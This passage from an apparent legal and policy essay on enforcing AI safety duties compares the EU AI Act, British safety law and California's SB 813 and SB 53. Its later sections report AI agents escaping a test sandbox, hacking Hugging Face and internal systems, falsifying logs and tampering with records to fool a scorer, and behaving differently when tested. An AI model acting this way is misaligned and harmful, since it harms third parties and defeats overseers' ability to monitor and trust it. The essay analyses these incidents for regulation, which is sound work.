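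xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It supported the code's safety provisions but thought that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter went too far. It must therefore show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright obligations.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He warned that it would hold back frontier AI development in Europe, and cited a letter in which more than 40 large European companies had asked the Commission to pause the Act. In May 2026 Christoph still described Meta as the most prominent provider that had not signed.

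Kaplan's complaint about scope has some basis. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or require a formal decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. But it is hard to "assess and mitigate" risk without deciding whether the mitigation is enough, and a code that only repeated the Act would be useless as guidance. His complaint about uncertainty is a weaker reason not to sign, because the Act still binds Meta, which now knows less about what the Commission will accept.

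### What a provider gains by signing

Articles 53 and 55 contain nearly identical provisions on codes and standards. Each gives a provider three ways to show that it complies:

- It may "rely on codes of practice" until a harmonised standard is published.
- It may comply with a harmonised standard, which gives it a "presumption of conformity" with the obligations that the standard covers.
- Otherwise, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

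A harmonised standard is one that the Commission asks a European standards body to write and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission must presume that a provider following the standard complies, unless it can prove otherwise.

The GPAI Code creates no such presumption. A provider can use it to argue that it complies, and because the AI Office has judged the code adequate, it would need a good reason to disagree. But under the code's own terms, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. The difference is partly due to how standards and codes are made. Standards bodies usually take years, and the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. Experts wrote the code in under ten months, for an industry with little settled practice, so it would have been rash to give their first attempt the same legal force.

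The practical benefits of signing come mostly from the guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's oversight of signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Non-signatories have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, and the guidelines suggest a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the code. Even a provider that rejects the code may therefore have to go through it line by line. Christoph adds that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show providers how the AI Office plans to use its time.

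Signing a code can also affect a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breached its obligations up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider made in a code. Article 101 does not specify whether those commitments should reduce the fine, but the guidelines treat them as a possible mitigating factor. This is reasonable if a provider followed the code and still fell short. A reduction would be odd for a provider that ignored the code it signed, and the Commission could even use the signature as evidence that the provider knew what was expected and was at least negligent.

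Article 101 also mentions a second kind of commitment. If the Commission finds a systemic risk, a provider can offer specific remedies during talks with the AI Office. Christoph explains that the Commission can make these remedies legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Signing the GPAI Code does not by itself make its commitments binding in this way.

### A firm that thinks it has a better method

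Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. The GPAI Code calls for outside evaluators to test the model. The developer instead has thousands of AI agents attack it for a month, because it believes they will find more faults than outside evaluators would. None of the code's exceptions applies.

Britain has no approved code for AI, but suppose one contained the same step and HSE prosecuted the developer under section 3 of the 1974 Act for exposing the public to risk. The prosecutor would have to prove that the developer had not used outside evaluators, which would take one witness. The developer would then have to satisfy the court that it had met its duty anyway. It could call its own engineers, disclose what the agents found and compare the results with those of outside teams on earlier models. If the experts on each side were equally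 convincing, the developer would lose on that point.

In the EU, a developer that had signed the code could no longer rely on it for outside testing and would have to persuade the Commission that its own method was adequate. The code would help somewhat, because its safety chapter says providers should get recognition for alternatives that are more efficient and at least as safe. But the Commission would make the first decision, and could ask for more information, evaluate the model itself or require further measures.

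The Commission would need to find that the developer had breached Article 55 before it could impose a fine. Skipping a step in a voluntary code is not in itself a breach. The Act does not specify who bears the burden of proof, but in competition cases the EU courts require the Commission to prove an infringement and give the company the benefit of the doubt. If the courts did the same here, and the experts on each side were equally convincing, the developer would probably escape the fine. The Commission might still be entitled to tell the developer that it had not demonstrated compliance. No court has yet had to reconcile those two outcomes.

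A developer that had never signed the code would face the same test on every part of it, not only on one skipped step. A developer that followed a harmonised standard would be much safer. If the standard covered testing but did not require outside evaluators, the Commission would have to overcome the presumption of conformity by showing that the developer's testing was inadequate.

The British rule seems better suited to this dispute. The developer chose the method and holds all the data about it, so it can best show whether the method works. If the method is better, the developer should be able to win, and other developers will learn about it. The main danger is that a bad code would put the burden of proof on firms that were right to ignore it. HSE's duty to consult reduces this danger, but a regulator should approve a step only if it has decent evidence that the step improves safety.

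### California's SB 813

A safe harbour gives a code, standard or certificate more weight by protecting firms that comply from liability. California's Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a fairly strong example. Under an early version, described in the bill history on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have approved private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. Each would have certified AI models under its own plan for keeping risk acceptable. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged their property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care.

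The presumption would not have given developers immunity, because the injured person could have tried to rebut it. But in an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must already prove that the defendant was careless. The presumption would have added an official reason to believe the developer, which someone without access to the company's records would have struggled to overcome. The law firm Pillsbury told clients in April 2025 that certification could become "a strategic asset that delivers legal protection and reputational advantage".

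By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption. It now proposed a state commission on AI standards and renamed the private bodies independent verification organisations. In July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), McNerney agreed to several amendments, including a clause on how much weight an audit would carry in court. The legislature later dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

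The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating these organisations. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is close to SB 1047's wording on a developer's safety protocol. Read literally, SB 813 makes the fact of an audit relevant whatever the auditor found, so courts will have to look at the findings as well. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, and unlike section 17 of the British Act, SB 813 does not shift any burden onto a firm that departs from one.

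The table compares these options, from the point of view of a firm accused of doing too little.

| Document | If the firm followed it | If the firm did something else |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HSE guidance | HSE will normally accept that it did enough | The prosecution can cite the guidance as evidence |
| British approved code | HSE accepts that it did enough on the matters covered | The firm must show that it complied another way |
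| GPAI Code | The firm can rely on it, but not conclusively | The firm must demonstrate adequate alternatives to the Commission |
| EU harmonised standard | The law presumes that the firm complied | The firm loses the presumption |
| SB 813, early version | The court presumes reasonable care if the model was certified | The firm loses the presumption |
| SB 813 as enacted | The audit is relevant evidence | The law imposes no liability for this alone |

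### Should following a code protect the developer?

The main argument for a safe harbour is predictability. A developer that fears an unpredictable jury can spend its money on meeting a known standard, which would answer much of the fair-notice objection to duties of reasonable care. A safe harbour could also lead developers to accept outside scrutiny that they would otherwise resist, and let experts update the standards without a new statute. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported SB 813, told the Assembly committee that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect.

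But a safe harbour needs a sound standard behind it, and AI testing is immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to, and that experts disagree about the key risks. Even the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, writing to legislators about a related bill, called the current AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". A court that presumed reasonable care because of such an audit would be trusting it more than most people in the field do.

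A safe harbour could also freeze practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. Approved codes can have the same problem. HSE's legionella code went from 2000 to 2013 without a new edition, long enough for a frontier model to have dozens of successors. A British firm can at least depart from an old code and defend a better method, but a safe harbour gives it a reason not to. Suppose researchers invent a test that catches deceptive behaviour the certified tests miss. A certified developer already has legal protection, so running the new test could only cost it money and produce evidence that it knew about a danger.

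The other worry is industry capture. Under the early version of SB 813, developers could have chosen among several private certifiers, and a certifier that failed too many models might have lost customers to a more lenient one. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which protect their reputations because a single fraud can destroy a firm, as Enron's destroyed Arthur Andersen. But Andersen collapsed only after Enron did, when investors had already lost their money. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

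SB 813 as enacted deals with some of this. An organisation may charge the developer it assesses a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the developer must not control its conclusions. The agency can plan for suspending organisations with conflicts of interest. Independence will still be expensive. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of AI computing credits, which OpenAI paid for. This suggests that few outsiders could afford a serious investigation without help from the company under investigation, though it does not show that METR was biased.

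On balance, following a good AI code should count as evidence of reasonable care, but it should not yet give developers a safe harbour. A developer that departs from a code should have to explain why its own method was adequate. This gives developers most of the predictability they want, since few prosecutors would bring a case against a firm that had followed the regulator's code in good faith. A presumption of compliance might become reasonable later for particular tests with a record of finding real faults, but the regulator should be able to withdraw it quickly.

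### The outside evaluators in the December 2026 bills

The outside evaluators in McNerney's December bill are the independent verification organisations of SB 813. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits, but it does not designate verification organisations.

SB 813 created a legal category for evaluators, but the agency has not yet designated any. It can take until 2028 to set the criteria, though Newsom has ordered it to move faster. If the legislature makes oversight mandatory before the agency designates any evaluators, developers will have a duty they cannot yet fulfil.

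Newsom's administration also wants to go beyond voluntary audits. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a report in November that recommends state-set baseline standards and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. A mandatory baseline would set specific rules, so a developer could not avoid it by showing that another method was better. Codes would still matter for anything the baseline did not cover.

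Illinois's SB 315 already requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to report on whether they have substantially complied with the law, which includes following their own safety frameworks. A developer that followed a weak framework could still get a clean report. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having licensed verification organisations assess whether each framework is adequate. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision under which independent evaluators would themselves test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The state's House has not agreed to it, and the provision will lapse unless both chambers pass the same text by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

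## How can a breach be proved before anyone is harmed?

An outside evaluator may find a weakness in a developer's safeguards before anyone is hurt, but whether that finding can support a case against the developer depends on the law. Negligence law normally gives no remedy until someone has suffered damage. Safety statutes often let the state act against a firm that has only created a risk, and Britain's also makes the firm prove that it took enough precautions. The AI laws now in force do not require harm either, but none clearly puts that burden of proof on the developer.

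### Liability for creating a risk

Negligence law exists mainly to compensate people, so someone who has suffered no loss has no claim. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody owes no damages, though the police can still fine her. Damage also helps to prove a case, because after an explosion investigators know that something went wrong and roughly where to look. An enforcer who acts earlier has to prove the danger in some other way.

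The leading British case on how much danger prosecutors must prove is R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum (1993). Two cooling towers on one of the museum's buildings contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. Nobody had caught it, and the museum was charged "following an inspection of its water cooling plant", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 08 November 1989 vol 159 c636W* (1989). The museum argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because "risk" in section 3 of the 1974 Act includes a possibility of danger. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* reports that the judges thought requiring actual danger would mean the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act.

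The prosecution must still prove a real risk, not a fanciful or hypothetical one. In R v Porter (2008), a three-year-old at a private school jumped from some playground steps, injured his head and later died in hospital. The Court of Appeal quashed the headmaster's conviction because the steps were an ordinary part of life and the prosecution had not proved such a risk. A breach therefore depends on the risk rather than the outcome, which is why the museum had broken the law even though nobody fell ill.

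The prosecutors in the museum case could rely on settled medical knowledge, since contaminated cooling towers had already killed people elsewhere. The closest AI equivalent might be a test showing that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or a record showing that it escaped from its test environment. Experts may disagree about whether either would lead to harm. A developer could cite Porter and call the risk hypothetical, though that argument gets weaker each time a model escapes.

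### Who has to prove that the precautions were enough?

Section 40 of the 1974 Act makes these cases easier to prosecute. The prosecution must show that the firm exposed someone to a risk. The firm must then prove that taking further precautions was not reasonably practicable, and it loses if the jury finds the evidence on that point evenly balanced.

Davies v HSE (2002) tested whether this was fair. Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing digger crushed one of his subcontractors to death. He argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal agreed that it cut into the presumption, because a jury could convict someone "while a reasonable doubt exists", but held that the cut was justified. A later judgment, the Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), summarises the reasons:

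- Firms choose to enter a regulated activity, usually for profit, and accept the controls that come with it.
- The prosecution still has to prove that the firm owed a duty and that someone was at risk.
- The firm knows what it did and why, so it should not find its defence difficult to prove.
- Without section 40, trials would concentrate on what the regulator thought the firm should have done, and the regulator might struggle if only the defendant had the relevant expertise.
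- The defendant could not go to prison.

The last reason stopped applying in 2008, when Parliament introduced prison sentences of up to two years, but the House of Lords still approved Davies that year.

In AH Ltd, a nursing home company and one of its directors were awaiting trial over a resident who died of burns from scalding bathwater. The company's lawyer argued that section 40 was no longer necessary, because HSE has ample powers to investigate, both sides usually call experts, and prosecutors always end up explaining what the defendant should have done. The Court of Appeal considered itself bound by the House of Lords, so it did not have to answer these arguments. They are fairly persuasive for a nursing home, since a regulator can know as much about bath valves as the home does, but much less so for a frontier developer, which usually knows far more about its model than any regulator.

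However, Davies assumed that the defendant could readily prove the relevant facts. An AI developer knows which precautions it took, but it may not know how dangerous its model is or how much another safeguard would have helped. In the earlier example of a $30 million containment measure, the developer's experts thought it would cut the yearly probability of an escape by 0.05 percentage points, and the regulator's experts thought 0.5. If a court finds neither estimate more convincing, the developer wins under the ordinary rule and may well lose under section 40. A reversed burden would therefore decide AI cases more often than nursing home cases. It would give developers a strong reason to measure their risks, but it would also penalise some that had tried and failed to do so.

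### Could American or European law reverse the burden?

In an American criminal case, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. In Patterson v. New York (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a defendant to prove a defence, as long as the state had proved the crime. An American copy of section 40 would be vulnerable under that rule, because the Court of Appeal treated reasonable practicability as part of the British offence. Legislators could try to avoid this by making it a crime to expose the public to a serious risk, with reasonable care as a defence.

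Legislators have much more freedom to reverse the burden of proof for civil penalties, which both SB 1047 and SB 53 use. SB 53 already does so in one situation. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than section 40 imposes, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Under California's Proposition 65, a business that exposes people to a listed carcinogen without warning them must prove that the exposure poses no significant risk. A similar clause for AI could shift the burden to the developer once the Attorney General had shown that a model had a dangerous capability or had escaped its developer's control.

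European courts accept reversed burdens of proof within limits. In Salabiaku v. France (1988), a man had collected a trunk at a Paris airport that turned out to contain cannabis, and French law presumed he was smuggling it. The European Court of Human Rights allowed such presumptions if they stay within reasonable limits and preserve the rights of the defence. Under EU competition law, once the Commission proves that an agreement restricts competition, the companies must prove that its benefits justify it.

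The EU could amend the AI Act along the same lines. The Commission would have to prove that a model posed a systemic risk, and the provider would have to prove that it had done enough about it. The current Act only partly does this, by requiring a provider that follows neither a code nor a standard to show that its own methods are adequate.

Splitting the burden of proof in this way would suit AI better than reversing it completely. The regulator would first have to prove a real risk, so it could not make a developer justify itself merely because its model was large.

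### Which AI laws require harm?

SB 1047 required harm for most fines but not for court orders. If a developer breached its safety duties and no harm or theft resulted, the bill allowed a fine only if the violation "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The bill set no minimum amount of damage for a fine, so a developer that had breached its duties could have been fined over a fairly small hack, even though the "critical harm" it had to guard against started at $500 million.

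The word "imminent" would have caused more trouble. A model that can help make a pathogen may be very dangerous for a year without putting any particular person in imminent danger. The Attorney General could have obtained an injunction against its release, but perhaps not a fine. If so, a developer could have neglected its safeguards, waited for the state to notice, and paid little more than legal costs as long as it obeyed the injunction.

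Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 makes harm a condition of breach. A large developer that breaks its own framework can owe a penalty under SB 53 even if nothing goes wrong, though the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate "possible" systemic risks, including any that arise from developing, releasing or using a model, according to *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. A provider can therefore breach it before any of those risks materialise.

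The laws also differ in how soon a developer must report an incident:

| Law | Does a fine on a developer require harm? | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, or an imminent risk to public safety | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
| SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident, or the imminent risk |
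| RAISE Act as amended | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
| Article 55, EU AI Act | No | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the GPAI Code, depending on the harm | Under the GPAI Code, the provider learns that its model was involved |

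When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how many days it allows. Under SB 53, a developer that never looks into a strange alert could argue that it never "discovered" an incident. The New York wording, which Morrison Foerster sets out, makes that argument harder because the deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

The definition of an incident matters most. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require someone to have been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as such an incident unless it led to death or injury. The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception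 happened in a test designed to provoke it.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through, for example, a critical failure of technical controls. That is closer to offshore practice, where an operator has to report a significant gas leak even if nothing ignites. HSE can count those leaks and inspect the platforms that have too many. Without SB 1047's rule, California will mostly learn about serious failures after they have injured someone.

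### What evidence exists before harm?

The most direct evidence comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Their main weakness is that results depend on how the developer sets up the test. OpenAI's technical report on the summer's incident describes an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks computer systems outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions OpenAI gives its customers. A developer could cite the low figure to defend a release, and an enforcer could cite the high one to attack the developer's internal testing. Both figures would be accurate, so a court would have to decide which set-up matched the conduct at issue.

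Models can also change their behaviour to suit how they expect to be judged. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) examined about 1,300 records of OpenAI's agents taking a hacking test. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The agents knew they were taking a test, and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records to check for cheating. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with those records to make cheating look like honest work.

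A bad test result is more useful to an enforcer than a good one. A model that behaves well may have recognised the test, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe to release. If a model attacks an outside system during a test, the result at least shows that it can do so and sometimes will, although the developer can still argue that the model took the exercise for a game.

Monitoring logs record what a model did, but a capable model may be able to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples they saw were small tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported on the same day that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different logs, but a defence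 lawyer could use the apparent contradiction to challenge the logs as evidence.

The agents' written reasoning was harder for them to disguise, and many openly wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer. But the records were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which the investigators called "often-unreliable". Logs are also useless if the developer has deleted them. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, but SB 53 has no such requirement.

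Incident reports can reveal a pattern that no single test would show, but they depend on the developer noticing the problem and deciding that it meets the legal definition. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst. Few of these incidents would likely meet the definition in California's SB 53. California and New York also require large developers to send regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York requires a summary every three months, but SB 53 lets the developer propose another reasonable schedule.

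Whistleblowers can reveal what a developer has left out of its reports. SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To qualify, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or poses a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who merely thinks the safeguards are poor may not qualify. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers. Morrison Foerster notes that the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. An employee who sees only one part of a problem may also misjudge how serious it is.

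A safety case is usually the weakest of these as evidence that a model is safe, because the developer writes it, but it can be very good evidence of a breach. If a developer claims in writing that its test agents cannot reach the internet, a single log entry showing an agent on the internet disproves the claim. The enforcer can then show that the developer's argument has failed without estimating the probability of a disaster.

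### The week before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's July 2026 incident is a good test of these ideas because the company later published a dated account of what it had seen. It was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately in an isolated environment, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test was scored.

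Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. On 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it announced this the next day.

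Anthropic had a similar problem that summer, when its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports*). Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests.

Suppose an inspector with full access to OpenAI's records had arrived on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's account suggests that the records would have shown the following:

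- **8 May:** An agent without internet access tried to get it by attacking an internal software service, and failed.
- **12–13 May:** Agents began leaving one another messages on that service.
- **26 May:** Agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around this time an internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- **26 June:** Agents taking the hacking test gained administrator control of the service.
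- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and the messages, but advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** After the service crashed, staff discovered the takeover and shut it down.
- **5–6 July:** OpenAI blocked the known weak points and told the software's maker about the flaw.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

The inspector could easily have proved that OpenAI's containment had failed more than once in six weeks, but proving what the company knew would have been harder. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew about the internet access in late May. OpenAI says that an internal team noticed the access, and that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board. That may explain the decision to resume, but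 it is a poor excuse, because a company that runs dangerous tests should make sure that such reports reach the people who can stop the tests.

The inspector would also have had to identify a duty that OpenAI had breached. Section 3 of the British Act would have been hard to apply, because it covers risks to health or safety, and nothing in the records pointed to physical injury. The prosecution could have argued that agents on the internet might attack a hospital, but the defence would have called that hypothetical. If the duty had also covered other people's property and computer systems, the case would have been strong, because the agents had already reached the internet without permission, and that is about as strong as the evidence of bacteria in the tower.

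Under a reversed burden of proof, OpenAI would have had to show that it could not reasonably have done more before resuming. It would probably have argued that it had fixed every flaw it knew about, and that the agents escaped again on 8 July through one nobody had known about. This is its best defence, and a court should take care not to judge the 7 July decision by what happened later. But a series of escapes is a reason to expect another, even if nobody can predict how it will happen.

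OpenAI had other precautions available. It later found that a review system it offers to customers would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions in the records it tested. Blocking those actions might have spoiled a test of the models' full ability, but alerting a person to them would not have. A security alert came on 19 July, about a week after the attack, and OpenAI cut the agents' network access within about a day. It could have done the same before resuming, though this would have delayed its research somewhat.

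Another possible precaution was to remove the impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents looked for ways to cheat when they could not succeed honestly. It is less clear that OpenAI should have known about this pattern by 7 July, since it described the pattern only in its later investigation.

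If SB 1047 had been law, the result would have depended on which duty the Attorney General tried to enforce. The main duty to install safeguards did not apply to a model the developer used only for training or "reasonable evaluation". A more general duty, which took effect before training began, required reasonable care to prevent models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To prove a breach of that duty, the Attorney General would have had to show an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million, and the records of 7 July contained little evidence of either. A failure to report would have been easier to prove, because staff had known about the takeover since 5 July and had until 8 July to report it. But OpenAI could have disputed whether the takeover "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm.

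SB 53 was in force but would have helped even less. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the category for deception could have required a report. The agents' falsified records date from after 7 July, and the investigators found that they were meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the incident under SB 53 even after the attack. The Attorney General could still have compared the company's conduct with its published framework, but a penalty would have depended on what OpenAI had promised there about internal tests. California's complaint, filed in November, cites unfair competition and nuisance law on its first page instead.

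The wording of Article 55 fits these facts best. The Commission could have proved a breach by showing that OpenAI had failed to assess or mitigate a possible systemic risk, even if nobody had been harmed. But it would have had to show that escaping agents posed a systemic risk, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers internal tests. In any case, the AI Office could not enforce the article until 2 August.

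Under all these laws, the inspector could have proved the failures much more easily than the size of the danger. A specific duty would have avoided most of this difficulty. If the law had required developers to keep test agents off the internet, and to stop testing after an escape until someone independent had approved the repairs, the records of 7 July would have been enough to prove a breach.

But no inspector had those records. The first METR and Redwood researchers arrived on 29 July, at OpenAI's invitation. They spent six days on site over three visits, and OpenAI twice gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. Wijk and colleagues praised the company's openness, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They had also agreed not to assess whether its safeguards had worked, which is what an enforcer would most need to know.

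## Should inspectors or attorneys general enforce the duty?

Inspectors should do most of the enforcement, with an attorney general as backup. An inspectorate can demand a developer's records before anyone has been hurt. An attorney general usually starts after the harm has occurred and needs a judge's help to force a company to do anything, but can use broad older laws to fill gaps in the new ones. California has so far relied on its Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in November 2026.

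### How inspectorates work

A British safety inspector can enter a workplace, copy documents and require staff to answer questions. If she thinks an activity risks serious injury, she can serve a notice that stops it immediately. The firm can appeal to a tribunal, but the notice stays in force in the meantime unless the tribunal suspends it.

Nuclear regulators have even more control. In March 2018 the energy company EDF shut down a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland for inspection and found that its graphite core was cracking faster than expected. EDF could not restart it until the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear inspectorate, agreed that it was safe. ONR agreed in August 2020 and allowed only about six months of operation. Until it was convinced, ONR could keep the reactor shut without proving how likely the cracks were to cause an accident, as a prosecutor would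 have had to do.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They see the plant every day, and the NRC reassigns them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. Both nuclear regulators recover most of their costs from the industry, so a specialist inspectorate need not cost taxpayers much.

Even so, an inspectorate can become too sympathetic to the firms it regulates. In late 2001 the NRC suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The operator asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's resident inspectors had missed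 the problem. Its Inspector General concluded that concern for the operator's finances had influenced the delay, and that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting.

Politicians can also weaken an inspectorate. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without stating a cause. An AI inspectorate would face both kinds of pressure. It would also have to recruit from the companies it inspects, which pay far more than governments do.

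### Do inspections prevent harm?

The best evidence comes from California, where the workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 firms that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar firms that it could have picked but did not. Because the agency picked firms at random, the inspections are the most likely cause of any later difference between the two groups.

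Injury rates at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% compared with firms that were not inspected, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers estimated that an average inspection saved about $355,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. Firms might have discouraged staff from reporting minor injuries, but serious injuries also fell.

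*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), by the same researchers, found a similar effect for federal inspections, which reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The Californian result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke.

Both studies compared inspected firms with uninspected ones, not inspectors with attorneys general. They also depended on injuries being common enough to count, so nobody could run the same experiment on a handful of AI developers and a type of disaster that has not happened yet. The studies do weaken the claim that inspections only produce paperwork, and inspectors of AI developers could test that claim on smaller failures, such as AI systems escaping from test environments.

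There is also evidence that publicity, which attorneys general are good at generating, improves compliance. One of the three researchers, Matthew Johnson, studied what happened after OSHA began issuing press releases about firms with large fines. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), he estimated that a single press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. Lawsuits against famous companies get far more attention than an OSHA press release. But for publicity to have this effect, other firms must be able to see what the offender did wrong, which is easier with a missing guardrail than with a flaw in an AI developer's private test environment.

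### Tobacco, opioids and lead paint

Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994, 30 years after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1998 the largest manufacturers settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. The litigation also made millions of internal documents public. Congress did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco until 2009, so the attorneys general imposed these limits more than a decade before any inspector could have.

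The settlement also prompted much of the scholarship on regulation by litigation. In *Regulation through Litigation* (2002), edited by the economist Kip Viscusi, critics argued that the settlement worked like a cigarette tax that no legislature had passed, because the companies' payments depended on sales and smokers bore most of the cost. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak's *Regulation by Litigation* (2009) objects that officials who make rules through lawsuits avoid the public consultation that normal rulemaking requires. Lytton's *Using Tort Litigation to Enhance Regulatory Policy Making* (2008), by contrast, argues that lawsuits can help regulators by uncovering information and forcing neglected problems onto the agenda.

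Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different stages of a case. Discovery, in which each party must hand over relevant documents, is useful even to a future regulator. The critics' objection applies mainly to the settlement, where a few lawyers may privately write rules for a whole industry.

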